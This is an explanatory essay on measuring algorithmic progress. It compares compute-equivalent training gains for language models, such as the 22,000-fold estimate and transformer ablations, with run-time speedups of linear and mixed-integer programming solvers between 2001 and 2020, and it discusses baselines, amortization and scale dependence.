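# Comparing training-compute equivalents with run-time speedups of solvers and search engines

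## What the two kinds of number measure

Algorithmic progress is the part of a computer program's improvement that comes from better methods rather than from faster or additional machines. Researchers usually state it as the ratio of the computation the old method needs to the computation the new one needs for the same result. For language models, the best-known ratio is 22,000. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) extrapolated it from a fitted trend for 2014 to 2023, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) quotes it for 2012 to 2023. For linear programming, a kind of optimization common in industrial planning, the ratio is nine. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) measured it between the best programs of about 2001 and the best of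 2020, excluding the gain from faster computers.

Both figures can be converted to a doubling time, which is the time in which efficiency doubles, assuming steady exponential growth. It equals the length of the period divided by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. A 22,000-fold gain over nine years means a doubling every seven and a half months, and a ninefold gain over 19 years means a doubling every six years. Ho and colleagues print a chart of this sort, with linear programming, chess and machine learning on the same axis and a line for the two-year doubling of Moore's law. Such a chart would show methods for language models improving about ten times as fast as methods for linear programs. The 22,000-fold gain applies to building a model, which happens once, while the ninefold gain applies to every run of a solver, so whether the two figures belong in one table depends on the table's purpose.

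### Training, solving and searching

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train a language model, a developer feeds it billions or trillions of tokens of text, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the network computes a probability for each possible next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct token, so a lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes this process as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, of a very large body of data. A second stage, reinforcement learning, then teaches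 the model to write code, solve science problems and act as an assistant. As Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the loss from the first stage, pretraining, does not depend on the second.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations performed once to train a model. For a standard network with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of training text, it is roughly $6ND$. Run-time compute is the number of operations each later use of the model takes, usually estimated at $2N$ per token. Training on $D$ tokens therefore takes about as many operations as running the trained model on $3D$ tokens.

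A solver has no such stage and starts each problem from nothing. A linear program (LP) is the problem of minimizing a linear quantity, such as cost, under linear constraints. The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the region that the constraints allow, while barrier methods move through its interior. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also requires some variables to be whole numbers, such as the number of warehouses to open, which generally makes the problem much harder. The standard approach is branch and bound. The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement and solves the resulting LP. If a variable that must be whole comes out at 2.5, the solver splits the problem in two, one part with the variable at most 2 and one with it at least 3, and treats each part the same way. It drops any part that provably cannot beat the best whole-number solution found so far. When no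 parts remain, the solver has proved that this solution is optimal. SAT solvers decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true.

A chess engine also searches, but its search does not end in a proof. It builds a tree of possible moves and replies from the current position, down to some depth. A scoring function estimates which side is better off at the end of each line, and the engine works backwards from these estimates to choose a move, assuming that each side plays its best move. It can skip lines that could not change its choice. With more time, it can search deeper and usually finds a better move. Elo ratings measure engine strength. A lead of $d$ points predicts an average score of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ per game, with a draw counting as half, so a 100-point lead predicts a score of 64 per cent.

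### The two ratios, and effective compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, give a recipe for the compute-equivalent gain. Train a model with the new technique on a budget $C$ and record its performance. Then estimate the budget $C'$ at which the old technique would have performed equally well. The gain is

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

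If the new technique needs $10^{21}$ operations and the old one would need $5\times10^{21}$ to reach the same performance, the gain is 5. Often nobody has run the larger training job, so researchers predict the numerator, $C'$, from a scaling law, a curve of performance against compute fitted to smaller runs.

The run-time speedup is simpler:

$$\text{run-time speedup} = \frac{t_{\text{old}}}{t_{\text{new}}},$$

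with both programs on the same problem and the same hardware. A solver that takes 10 seconds where its predecessor took 90 has a speedup of 9. Here somebody has usually timed both runs, and the difficulty lies in averaging. Suppose an old solver takes 100 seconds on each of two problems, and a new one takes 1 second on one and 100 on the other. The geometric mean of the two speedups is 10, while the ratio of total times is about 2. Koch and colleagues use a variant of the geometric mean. A benchmark reproduced by Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, adds up total times. Two more conventions matter. A benchmark has a time limit, after which it stops the solver and counts the problem as unsolved; entering the limit as if it were the running time makes a slow old solver look better than it was. And Koch and colleagues compare virtual best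 solvers, imagined programs that always pick the fastest of several real ones for each problem.

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain, which gives the amount of compute the old methods would have needed to reach the same performance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth in physical training compute at about 4.5-fold a year and the gain from algorithms at about threefold a year, which together make effective compute grow more than tenfold a year.

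Sources use these terms differently, though. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses "effective compute" to mean the amount of research work that a fixed stock of chips supplies when *running* trained models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls one model more efficient than another if it needs less compute for training or inference (running the model) to reach the same performance. A claim that efficiency tripled can therefore refer to either training compute or inference compute.

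### Four questions to ask of a ratio

A ratio of this kind has no unit. Operations divided by operations, or seconds divided by seconds, leave a bare number, and a 9 looks the same whether it came from a training budget or a stopwatch. Four questions recover what the division removed:

1. What stays fixed between the old method and the new one?
2. Which compute does the ratio count?
3. Over how many uses does the cost spread?
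4. At what problem size or compute budget does the ratio hold?

The result held fixed in the comparison depends on the system. For an LP or MILP solver, it is the optimum together with the proof of optimality, which is a very firm standard. For a chess engine, it is a playing strength, known only through match results. For a language model, it is usually the loss on some chosen text, and two models with equal loss can still differ in other ways. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the training compute. One can also fix the budget and measure how much performance rises, an alternative that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents alongside the usual method. The result is then measured in points of capability instead of as a compute ratio.

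Some published trends compare models that differ in both methods and compute budget. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on a sample of its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This is a ratio of slopes, and converting it into a compute-equivalent gain would require knowing how much compute each model used and what the older methods would have achieved with it.

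Hernandez and Brown counted the operations needed to train image classifiers to the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, because it took 22 times fewer passes over the training images and half as many operations per pass. Only the halving carries over to run time, so labeling a photograph with the finished network takes about half the arithmetic that AlexNet would require.

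A technique can reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance while increasing the compute needed to run the model. One technique that Davidson and colleagues survey generates 100 candidate answers to a maths problem, has a second model rate them and submits the best. They estimate that this improves performance more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would, but uses 200 times as much compute per answer.

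Amortization means spreading one-time compute over all the uses that benefit from it, so that each use counts as its share of that compute plus the compute needed to run it. Suppose a model takes 1,000 units of compute to train and 1 unit per use. An improvement that cuts training to 100 units and one that cuts each use to 0.1 units are both "tenfold".

| Uses | Total cost before | Training ten times cheaper | Each use ten times cheaper |
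|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,100 | 200 | 1,010 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 100,000 | 101,000 | 100,100 | 11,000 |

The break-even volume applies to a related choice, between a method that needs more compute up front and one that needs more per use. If an extra 500 units of training compute save half a unit per use, the savings equal the extra training compute after 1,000 uses. Davidson and colleagues similarly say of their own figures that one-time compute matters most to someone who wants to demonstrate a capability, while compute per use matters most to someone who deploys it widely. Neither ratio includes the labour of inventing the method.

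Many gains change with the compute budget or with the problem size, meaning whatever quantity determines how hard an instance is, such as the number of variables or constraints. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the compute-equivalent gain as a function of the budget. If $f(C)$ is the gain at budget $C$, the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old method with compute $C$. A single published multiplier is the value of that function at one budget.

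Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with $10^{25}$ operations in 2025 and another, with better algorithms, with $3\times10^{25}$ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would need $10^{26}$ operations to match the 2026 model, a gain of about 3. If the 2026 algorithms were run on the 2025 budget instead, the 2025 algorithms would need only $2.5\times10^{25}$ operations to match the result, so the same change in algorithms would count as a gain of 2.5.

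Solver speedups can also grow with problem size. Koch and colleagues cite an earlier study of one commercial solver in which the average speedup from 1997 to 2001 was 2.3-fold, but more than 20-fold on models with more than 500,000 rows of constraints. This dependence on size makes the 22,000-fold figure especially uncertain, because Ho and colleagues did not directly observe a gain even half that large in their data.

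### Three senses of "comparable"

Two quantities are comparable in the simplest sense if they have the same unit. Training compute and run-time compute both count operations, so a company can add them into one total. Solver times can also be roughly converted to operations if the processor's speed is known. But a shared unit doesn't make the improvement ratios comparable. In the table above, one tenfold improvement saves 900 units once, while the other saves 0.9 units per use.

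In a weaker sense, the two kinds of number are comparable if one can be converted into the other under stated assumptions. Dividing a training saving by a known number of uses gives a saving per use. If the rate at which extra run-time compute substitutes for extra training has been measured, one can also express a gain of one kind as a gain of the other. According to Hernandez and Brown, Katja Grace converted chess rating points into hardware terms by estimating how much Elo a doubling of hardware adds and crediting software with the improvement that Moore's law left unexplained. Each conversion is only as good as the rate it uses, which may change with scale.

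A training gain and a solver speedup may support the same claim even when nobody can convert one into the other. Both are evidence that better methods have often mattered about as much as faster chips, and the chart of doubling times is adequate if it is used only to support that claim.

Other arguments require a specific kind of efficiency. Economists who model AI research use a parameter $r$, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If efficiency doubles three times while research input doubles twice, $r = 1.5$. In the simpler models, an $r$ above 1 means that AI systems doing AI research could accelerate progress without any new hardware. Either kind of efficiency trend can be used to calculate $r$, but Tadepalli's model concerns the efficiency of running AI researchers, which is a run-time quantity.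 He takes its growth rate largely from a literature that includes the training estimates of Ho and of Gundlach and their colleagues, so he has to assume that the two kinds of efficiency improve at similar rates. Hernandez and Brown offer some support for this from image classification, with doubling times of 13 and 15 months at run time and 16 and 17 months in training, though they had only two run-time measurements. Tadepalli's central estimate of $r$ for efficiency is 1.07, which would fall below 1 if run-time efficiency improved even a tenth more slowly than training efficiency.

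## Training compute: from image classifiers to language models

Hernandez and Brown measured their 44-fold gain by re-implementing classifiers that other groups had published and testing them on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The comparison needs no scaling law, because the newer networks reached AlexNet's accuracy. Moore's law would have given a factor of about 11 from 2012 to 2019.

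Hernandez and Brown's method keeps the target fixed at its 2012 level. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, instead fitted a statistical model to image classifiers. Ho and colleagues cite them as finding that the required compute halved every nine months, whereas Hernandez and Brown had found that it halved about every sixteen months. Over seven years, halving every nine months reduces the required compute by a factor of roughly 650, so the two methods' estimates differ by a factor of about 15 on much the same task.

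### A trend fitted to 231 language models

Ho and colleagues took the statistical route for language models. They gathered results from about 200 papers and evaluated 25 models themselves. They kept 231 models for which they knew the publication date, the parameter count $N$, the number of training tokens $D$ and the loss on one of three standard test texts. Their starting point is a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

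$$L = E + \frac{P}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{Q}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains because text can't be fully predicted. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and a finite amount of training text. Ho and colleagues then multiply the parameter and token counts by factors that grow over the years, so a 2020 model behaves like an older model with more parameters and more text. They estimate how fast these factors grow by fitting the equation. Since training compute is about $6ND$, the two growth rates add. If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

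They compared about 90 versions of this model by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a 22,000-fold gain takes about ten years. Over the same ten years, the gain would be about 400-fold with a 14-month doubling time and about 17-million-fold with a 5-month one.

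The preferred version also assumes that the multipliers grow at the same rate for models of every size. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the exponents differed or changed over time, as they would if new methods helped large models more than small ones. Those versions did almost as well on the held-out results (an $R^2$ of 0.88 to 0.91, against about 0.91), so we can't tell from the data whether the gain depends on scale. This leaves much uncertainty about how to interpret the 22,000, because the compute spent on models grew enormously over the same period. Ho and colleagues found that this growth improved performance more than better algorithms did.

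### Taking a transformer apart

In a paper first posted in November 2025 and later revised, Gundlach and colleagues ran ablation experiments, starting from a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The transformer, a 2017 design that underlies most current language models, lets each position in a text draw directly on all earlier tokens. In an ablation, the experimenter swaps one component for an alternative, usually an older one, and measures how much more compute the network then needs to reach the same loss, in this case 5.3.

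| Component | What it does | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Rescales the numbers inside the network | Before each layer's main step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Optimizer | Turns prediction errors into parameter changes | AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67 |
| Position encoding | Marks the order of the tokens | Rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Activation function | Makes each layer non-linear | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
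| Learning-rate schedule | Sets the size of the training steps over time | Best of three common schedules | Under 1.05 |

Researchers often assume that such gains multiply. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied theirs, together with the gain from replacing an LSTM with an early transformer, and got a combined gain of 21.7. (An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, was the leading design before the transformer and reads one token at a time, carrying a running summary forward.) When they compared the complete modern transformer with the LSTM directly, the gain was 7.9.

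Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the small changes. If their separate effects multiplied, reverting the activation function, normalization, position encoding and schedule together would have raised the compute needed by a factor of 3.55, but it raised it by a factor of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in a Model T. Someone who tested engines this way would overrate the modern one. The size of the shortfall depends on the procedure, though. The 1.33 and the 7.9 come from curves fitted across several model sizes, while individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9. By the latter figures, the effects of the small changes come fairly close to multiplying, but the total is still well short of 21.7.

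The total gain at this scale is a factor of about 76, even with generous allowances from other studies for better training text, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs (networks that use only some of their parameters for each token). A factor of 290 remains unexplained.

### The gain as a function of compute

Gundlach and colleagues next trained both designs at a range of sizes, with transformers from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs from 1.6 million to 20.5 million, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the remaining, reducible loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, which is the same comparison as before ($3.4 + 1.9 = 5.3$), and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolated to compute budgets typical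 of 2017, the gap is about 77-fold, slightly above the 60-fold gain that Ho and colleagues attribute to the same transition.

The growth of the gap follows from the two power laws. Let the reducible loss be $A\,C^{-a}$ for the old method and $B\,C^{-b}$ for the new one. By definition, the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old method with compute $C$:

$$A\,C^{-a} = B\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right)^{-b}.$$

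Solving for the gain gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,1-a/b}.$$

If $a = b$, the power of $C$ drops out and the gain is the same at every budget. If $b > a$, the new method's loss falls more steeply, and the gain grows without limit as $C$ grows.

For the LSTM, the published fit has $A = 39.7$ and $a = 0.067$. For the modern transformer, $B = 86.2$ and $b = 0.093$. Then $(A/B)^{1/b}$ is about $2.4\times10^{-4}$, $1-a/b$ is about 0.28, and

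| LSTM's budget (operations) | Gain $f(C)$ |
|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | 7 |
| $10^{18}$ | 26 |
| $10^{20}$ | 94 |
| $10^{22}$ | 340 |

Each hundredfold increase in the budget multiplies the gain by about 3.6, even without further inventions. Under the same formula, the gain is below 1 for budgets under about $10^{13}$ operations, where the LSTM would be the better choice. Such budgets are far smaller than any Gundlach and colleagues fitted, but they illustrate the researchers' practical worry that a laboratory screening new methods on small models could reject one that would outperform the alternatives at full size.

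The function $f$ fixes the budget of the old method. Alternatively, one can fix the budget of the new method and calculate how much compute the old one would need to match it. The exponent then becomes $b/a - 1$, about 0.39, and the gain grows faster with the budget. An LSTM would need roughly 3,200 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with $10^{22}$ operations, whereas the table gives 340. The two conventions gave similar gains in Davidson's invented example, but here they differ by a factor of nearly ten, even though both use the same pair of curves.

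### Two large steps

Gundlach and colleagues identify two changes whose value depends on scale, the transformer and a new rule for dividing compute between parameters and training text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that developers put most of any increase in compute, $C$, into a larger model, with parameters growing as $C^{0.73}$ and training tokens only as $C^{0.27}$. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Assuming Chinchilla scaling is correct, Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much compute the older rule wastes. Their formula gives almost no loss at $10^{19}$ operations, a factor of 3.7 at $1.3\times10^{22}$ and about 7 at $10^{23}$. They have no record of which rule most developers followed, so the historical gain is less certain than the formula.

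Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction has three factors at $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023. Moving from the LSTM to a transformer trained on Kaplan's rule gives 352, rebalancing gives 3.7, and everything else gives 2.6, including a factor of 2 for mixtures of experts taken from the literature. The product is about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues use logarithms to calculate each one's share. The first two changes, which depend on scale, together give a factor of 1,309, and their share is $\ln 1{,}309 / \ln 3{,}360$, or 88 per cent. The move to the transformer alone accounts for 72 per cent.

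These totals appear to be calculated with the new model's budget held fixed. For the early transformer with a well-balanced budget, the published fits give about 230 if the LSTM has the 2023 budget and about 1,400 if the transformer has it. Only the second figure is close to 1,309. The reconstructed progress would be several times smaller if the LSTM's budget were held fixed instead.

The extrapolation also extends to a 2023 budget some 65,000 times larger than anything the team trained. By the $6ND$ rule, the largest transformer in the scaling experiments took about $2\times10^{17}$ operations. The final runs took three days on eight graphics processors. If the difference between the two exponents is off by 25 per cent either way, and the loss measured at $10^{16}$ operations stays fixed, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. Tuning adds further doubt because few people have studied how to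 scale LSTMs well. Better settings could narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers, much as later work narrowed the supposed gap between SGD and Adam-type optimizers.

The contrast between scales remains despite these doubts. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress over the decade was about 20-fold at $10^{16}$ operations, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in ten years. Language-model algorithms have therefore outpaced hardware mainly for developers with large budgets.

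### Progress relative to what?

If the gain depends on the compute budget, the measured rate of progress depends on which old method is the reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, identical in method, each trained with more compute than the last. Their gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, while their gain over ordinary transformers, which activate all their parameters for every token, stays at 2.

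Both answers are arithmetically correct. The training-compute budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year. Each larger budget widens the gap with the LSTM, and the calculation counts this widening as algorithmic progress. If budgets stopped growing, the gain would stop growing too. A trend measured from an old baseline is therefore weak evidence about how much next year's methods will improve on this year's.

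This dependence on scale also affects any attempt to estimate a single doubling time for the period. Much of what Ho and colleagues fitted as steady progress over time could be the effect of one architectural change whose benefit grew with training compute. The two explanations fit the past almost equally well, but they predict different rates of progress if compute growth slows.

### Disputes over the 22,000

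Whitfill (2025), in *Note on selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress*, objects to using published models as data. Compute budgets and the quality of methods are correlated, so a fit may attribute the effect of one to the other. According to Gundlach and colleagues' summary of the note, correcting for this may lower the estimate by about a factor of ten, to roughly 2,000.

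Their own estimate of 3,360 is similar and was reached by a different method, though its wide error range makes the agreement less impressive. It also does not contradict the original statistics, since it corresponds to 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, or a doubling every 11 months, which is within Ho and colleagues' interval of 5 to 14 months. The factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000 could come from better training text, better tokenizers, many small untested innovations or an error in the exponents.

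An objection from the other direction is that the ablations covered too few techniques. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists techniques that Gundlach and colleagues never tested, taken from DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two Chinese models with published methods. These include much finer-grained mixtures of experts, a compressed form of attention, prediction of several tokens at once and a new optimizer. Both models appeared after 2023, when the study's coverage ends, so the list is more relevant to recent progress than to the 22,000 figure.

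### Estimates from 2026

Training text was the largest omission from the experiments, and Patel and Han (2026) tested its effect directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text, then trained combinations of the two with up to $10^{19}$ operations. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text would have been an unfair measure for models trained on different texts. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, and if they multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a doubling every 13 months.

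The factor of 12 is well above the factor of about 3 that Gundlach and colleagues allow for data, and Patel and Han doubt that it holds for large models. A small network has little capacity and gains a lot from careful data selection, whereas a large one can absorb mediocre text and may do worse if strict filtering means training it on the same text many times. They also think that compute efficiency understates the value of the work on models, because much of that work made very large training runs possible by preventing numerical failures and memory shortages. Compute efficiency is a ratio of the budgets two methods need for equal performance, so it can't be calculated for a run that the old method could not have completed.

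How much the reference matters in practice is visible in Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a company's account of its own training method. Magic fitted scaling laws to its models and calculated how much less compute they need to match four open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download:

| Reference model | Private code | Research papers | Maths reasoning |
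|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29 | 24 | 72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48 | 45 | 127 |
| Kimi K2 | 31 | 41 | 58 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47 | 35 | 15 |

The same method yields gains from 15 to 127. Nemotron 3 Ultra is among the weakest references on code and the strongest on maths, presumably because its developers trained it on different data. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* examines a cleaner contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which entrants train a model of fixed size to a fixed loss as fast as they can. This is the closest thing in the field to timing a solver, but because the size and loss are fixed, it measures the gain at only one scale.

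### OpenAI's loss record

The newest evidence for the largest models is the record of pretraining loss that Pachocki published on 22 November 2026. It covers 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of the company's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for the evaluation organization METR, fitted two straight lines to this record. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, a sevenfold acceleration. At the later rate, the loss falls more in nine months than it did in the preceding three years. On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time.

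The record lists dates but not compute budgets, so it can't separate better algorithms from more compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same plot against training compute. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that both contributed to the break in February. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used compute that had become available in the meantime. If so, the break reflects the end of a delay, and extending the new slope would be a mistake. The explanation fits the timing, but it rests on public remarks and outside guesses about the size of OpenAI's runs.

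Even if the budgets were public, converting the loss into a compute ratio would still require the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code. According to 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and models began to produce a run of new mathematical results at about 0.76. As an illustration, using the exponent of 0.093 from Gundlach and colleagues' transformer, this fall is equivalent to $(0.91/0.76)^{1/0.093}$, or about 7 times the compute, if the irreducible loss is zero. If the irreducible loss is 0.5, it is equivalent to $(0.41/0.26)^{1/0.093}$, or about 130 times. Both figures measure effective compute, which includes the growth in physical compute.

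Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the figures could hide some of the progress made before 2026 and exaggerate the break. Magic avoids the problem by measuring loss per byte of text. The sample of held-out code is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges.

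Pretraining loss does not capture all progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss in OpenAI's record. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a general scale of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that capability among open-weight reasoning models with equal pretraining loss has risen about 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (interval 35 to 75). If closed models behave similarly, measuring gains by loss alone misses a large part of what developers have learned to do with a given amount of pretraining.

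### The four questions for training

What the comparison holds fixed, and the budget at which it holds, vary so much between studies that each gain needs both beside it:

| Comparison | Held fixed | Training budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy | AlexNet's own | 44 |
| Published language models, about ten years | Loss on standard texts | Any, by assumption | 22,000 |
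| LSTM to modern transformer, small scale | Loss of 5.3 on web text | About $10^{15}$ | 7.9 |
| LSTM to mixture-of-experts transformer, 2023 scale | Extrapolated loss | $1.3\times10^{22}$ | 3,360 |
| Better text, 2019–2025 | Average of ten benchmarks | $10^{19}$ | 12 |
| Better model recipes, 2019–2025 | Average of ten benchmarks | $10^{19}$ | 3.7 |

All these ratios measure compute by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. FlashAttention reorganizes the transformer's calculations to save time and energy without changing the number of operations, so it doesn't affect the ratios. Reasoning models are a harder case because they use much more compute to produce each answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

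Developers pay to train a model once and spread that cost over every later use, and they plan training with those uses in mind. Patel and Han note that frontier companies train models on up to 100 times as much data as the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run. Comparing only training budgets counts that extra training as inefficiency. This may inflate ratios such as Magic's if the developers of the reference models spent more on training to reduce running costs.

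## Linear and mixed-integer programming solvers

Rerunning an old solver costs almost nothing, unlike repeating a large training run. Anyone with a copy from 2001 can run it and the latest release on the same problem and compare their running times. But the measured speedups are hard to interpret because they depend on which problems the tester picks and the time limit the tester sets.

### Where the running time goes

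A solver's running time is the number of steps multiplied by the average time per step. The simplex method takes many quick steps, each of which solves systems of linear equations to move from one corner of the feasible region to a neighbouring corner with a lower objective value. Programmers have made these steps faster largely by skipping zero coefficients, which are common because each constraint in a real model usually involves only a few of the variables. Better rules for choosing the next corner have reduced the number of steps.

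Barrier methods take far fewer steps than simplex, often only a few dozen, but each step requires a factorization, which rewrites a very large matrix as a product of simpler ones to make the equations easy to solve. Several processor cores can share a factorization, but programmers have had little success in spreading simplex over many cores. A barrier method also stops near the optimum without landing on a corner. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, counts crossover, the further step of moving to an optimal corner, as an integral part of the method. The solver records the corner as a list of variables, called a basis. Branch and bound depends on the basis because, when the solver splits a problem in two, each part differs from the original by a single bound, so simplex can continue from the old basis instead of starting again.

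For an MILP, the running time is roughly the number of parts, or nodes, multiplied by the time per node. Most newer techniques reduce the number of nodes. Presolve simplifies the problem before the search begins, and heuristics find good whole-number solutions early, which lets the solver discard more of the tree. Cutting planes are extra constraints that every whole-number solution satisfies but some fractional solutions violate. For example, if $2x + 2y \le 3$, then $x + y$ is at most 1.5, so it is at most 1 when both variables must be whole. Adding $x + y \le 1$ keeps every whole-number solution and removes fractional ones such as $x = 1$, $y = 0.5$, which would otherwise force the solver to branch.

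### Solvers of 2001 against solvers of 2020

Koch and colleagues' old virtual best solver is the fastest of CPLEX 7.0, Xpress 14.10 and, for LPs only, MOSEK 3.2, all commercial programs released between 2000 and 2003. Their new one is the fastest of CPLEX 12.10, Gurobi 9.0, Xpress 8.11 and, for LPs only, MOSEK 8.1 and COPT 1.4. They ran all the solvers at default settings on a desktop computer with an eight-core Intel i7 processor.

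To measure the hardware gain separately, they ran old code on this computer and on a Pentium III from the period. CPLEX 7's barrier method ran 21 times faster on the newer machine, averaged over 33 LPs, with speedups on individual LPs ranging from 16 to 47 times. In slides on the same work, Koch and colleagues report a second test on 16 network-flow problems, where the average time fell from 1,146 seconds to 56, again a factor of about 20. CPLEX 12.10 also took 56 seconds on the new machine, apparently because its code for this class of problem had not changed since version 7. Even the hardware factor is rough, because it fell to about 9 when other work kept the remaining cores busy and the average time rose to 121 seconds.

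| | LP | MILP |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the test | 60 | 339 |
| Solved by old and new within 24 hours | 56 | 105 |
| Average speedup on those, same computer | 9 | 50 |
| With the hardware gain of 20 included | 180 | 1,000 |

The average covers nearly all the LP test problems but fewer than a third of the MILPs, all of which the old programs could already solve. The old programs failed to finish 149 of the 240 benchmark problems in MIPLIB 2017, a standard public collection, within 24 hours on the modern computer. (The paper gives 156 in one place, but 149 matches its figure of 62 per cent.) On those 149, the new virtual best solver took 104 seconds on average and finished 123 of them in under ten minutes. Dividing a day by 104 seconds gives 830, but Koch and colleagues consider this number misleading and report the newly solvable problems separately from the speedup.

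Individual problems vary enormously. These examples compare the old programs on the Pentium III with the new ones on the i7, so they include the hardware gain:

| Problem | Total speedup | Seconds, old | Seconds, new | Nodes, old | Nodes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neos1171737 | 43,725 | 116,745 | 2.67 | 28,354 | 1 |
| cap6000 | 2,680 | 268 | 0.10 | 16,768 | 1 |
| qiu | 935 | 1,393 | 1.49 | 36,452 | 4,434 |
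| air05 | 209 | 440 | 2.11 | 1,961 | 2,189 |
| nw04 | 33 | 54 | 1.62 | 131 | 24 |

Dividing the total speedups by 20 leaves software speedups ranging from less than 2 times to about 2,200 times. On air05, the number of nodes rose slightly, so the whole software gain came from processing each node faster. On neos1171737, the new program proved optimality at the first node, and the solve time fell from 32 hours to less than three seconds.

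The 9 and the 50 also include some hardware progress. The new programs could use all eight cores, while the old ones used only one, except for some barrier codes. Extra cores are a hardware improvement, but programs have to be redesigned to use them, so the gain could be credited to either hardware or software. The test problems also bias the results in both directions. Solver companies have tuned their products on the MIPLIB problems for years, which makes the new programs look better. On the other hand, test collections tend to leave out kinds of model that current solvers handle badly, because practitioners avoid building them.

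Koch and colleagues attribute the LP gain mostly to better engineering, including presolve, parallel barrier codes and sparse-matrix handling. Theory contributed little in those two decades (the strongly polynomial LP algorithm came only in 2026). The fastest choice of program and method in 2020 beat the fastest in 2001, though often no single method in any one program had become faster.

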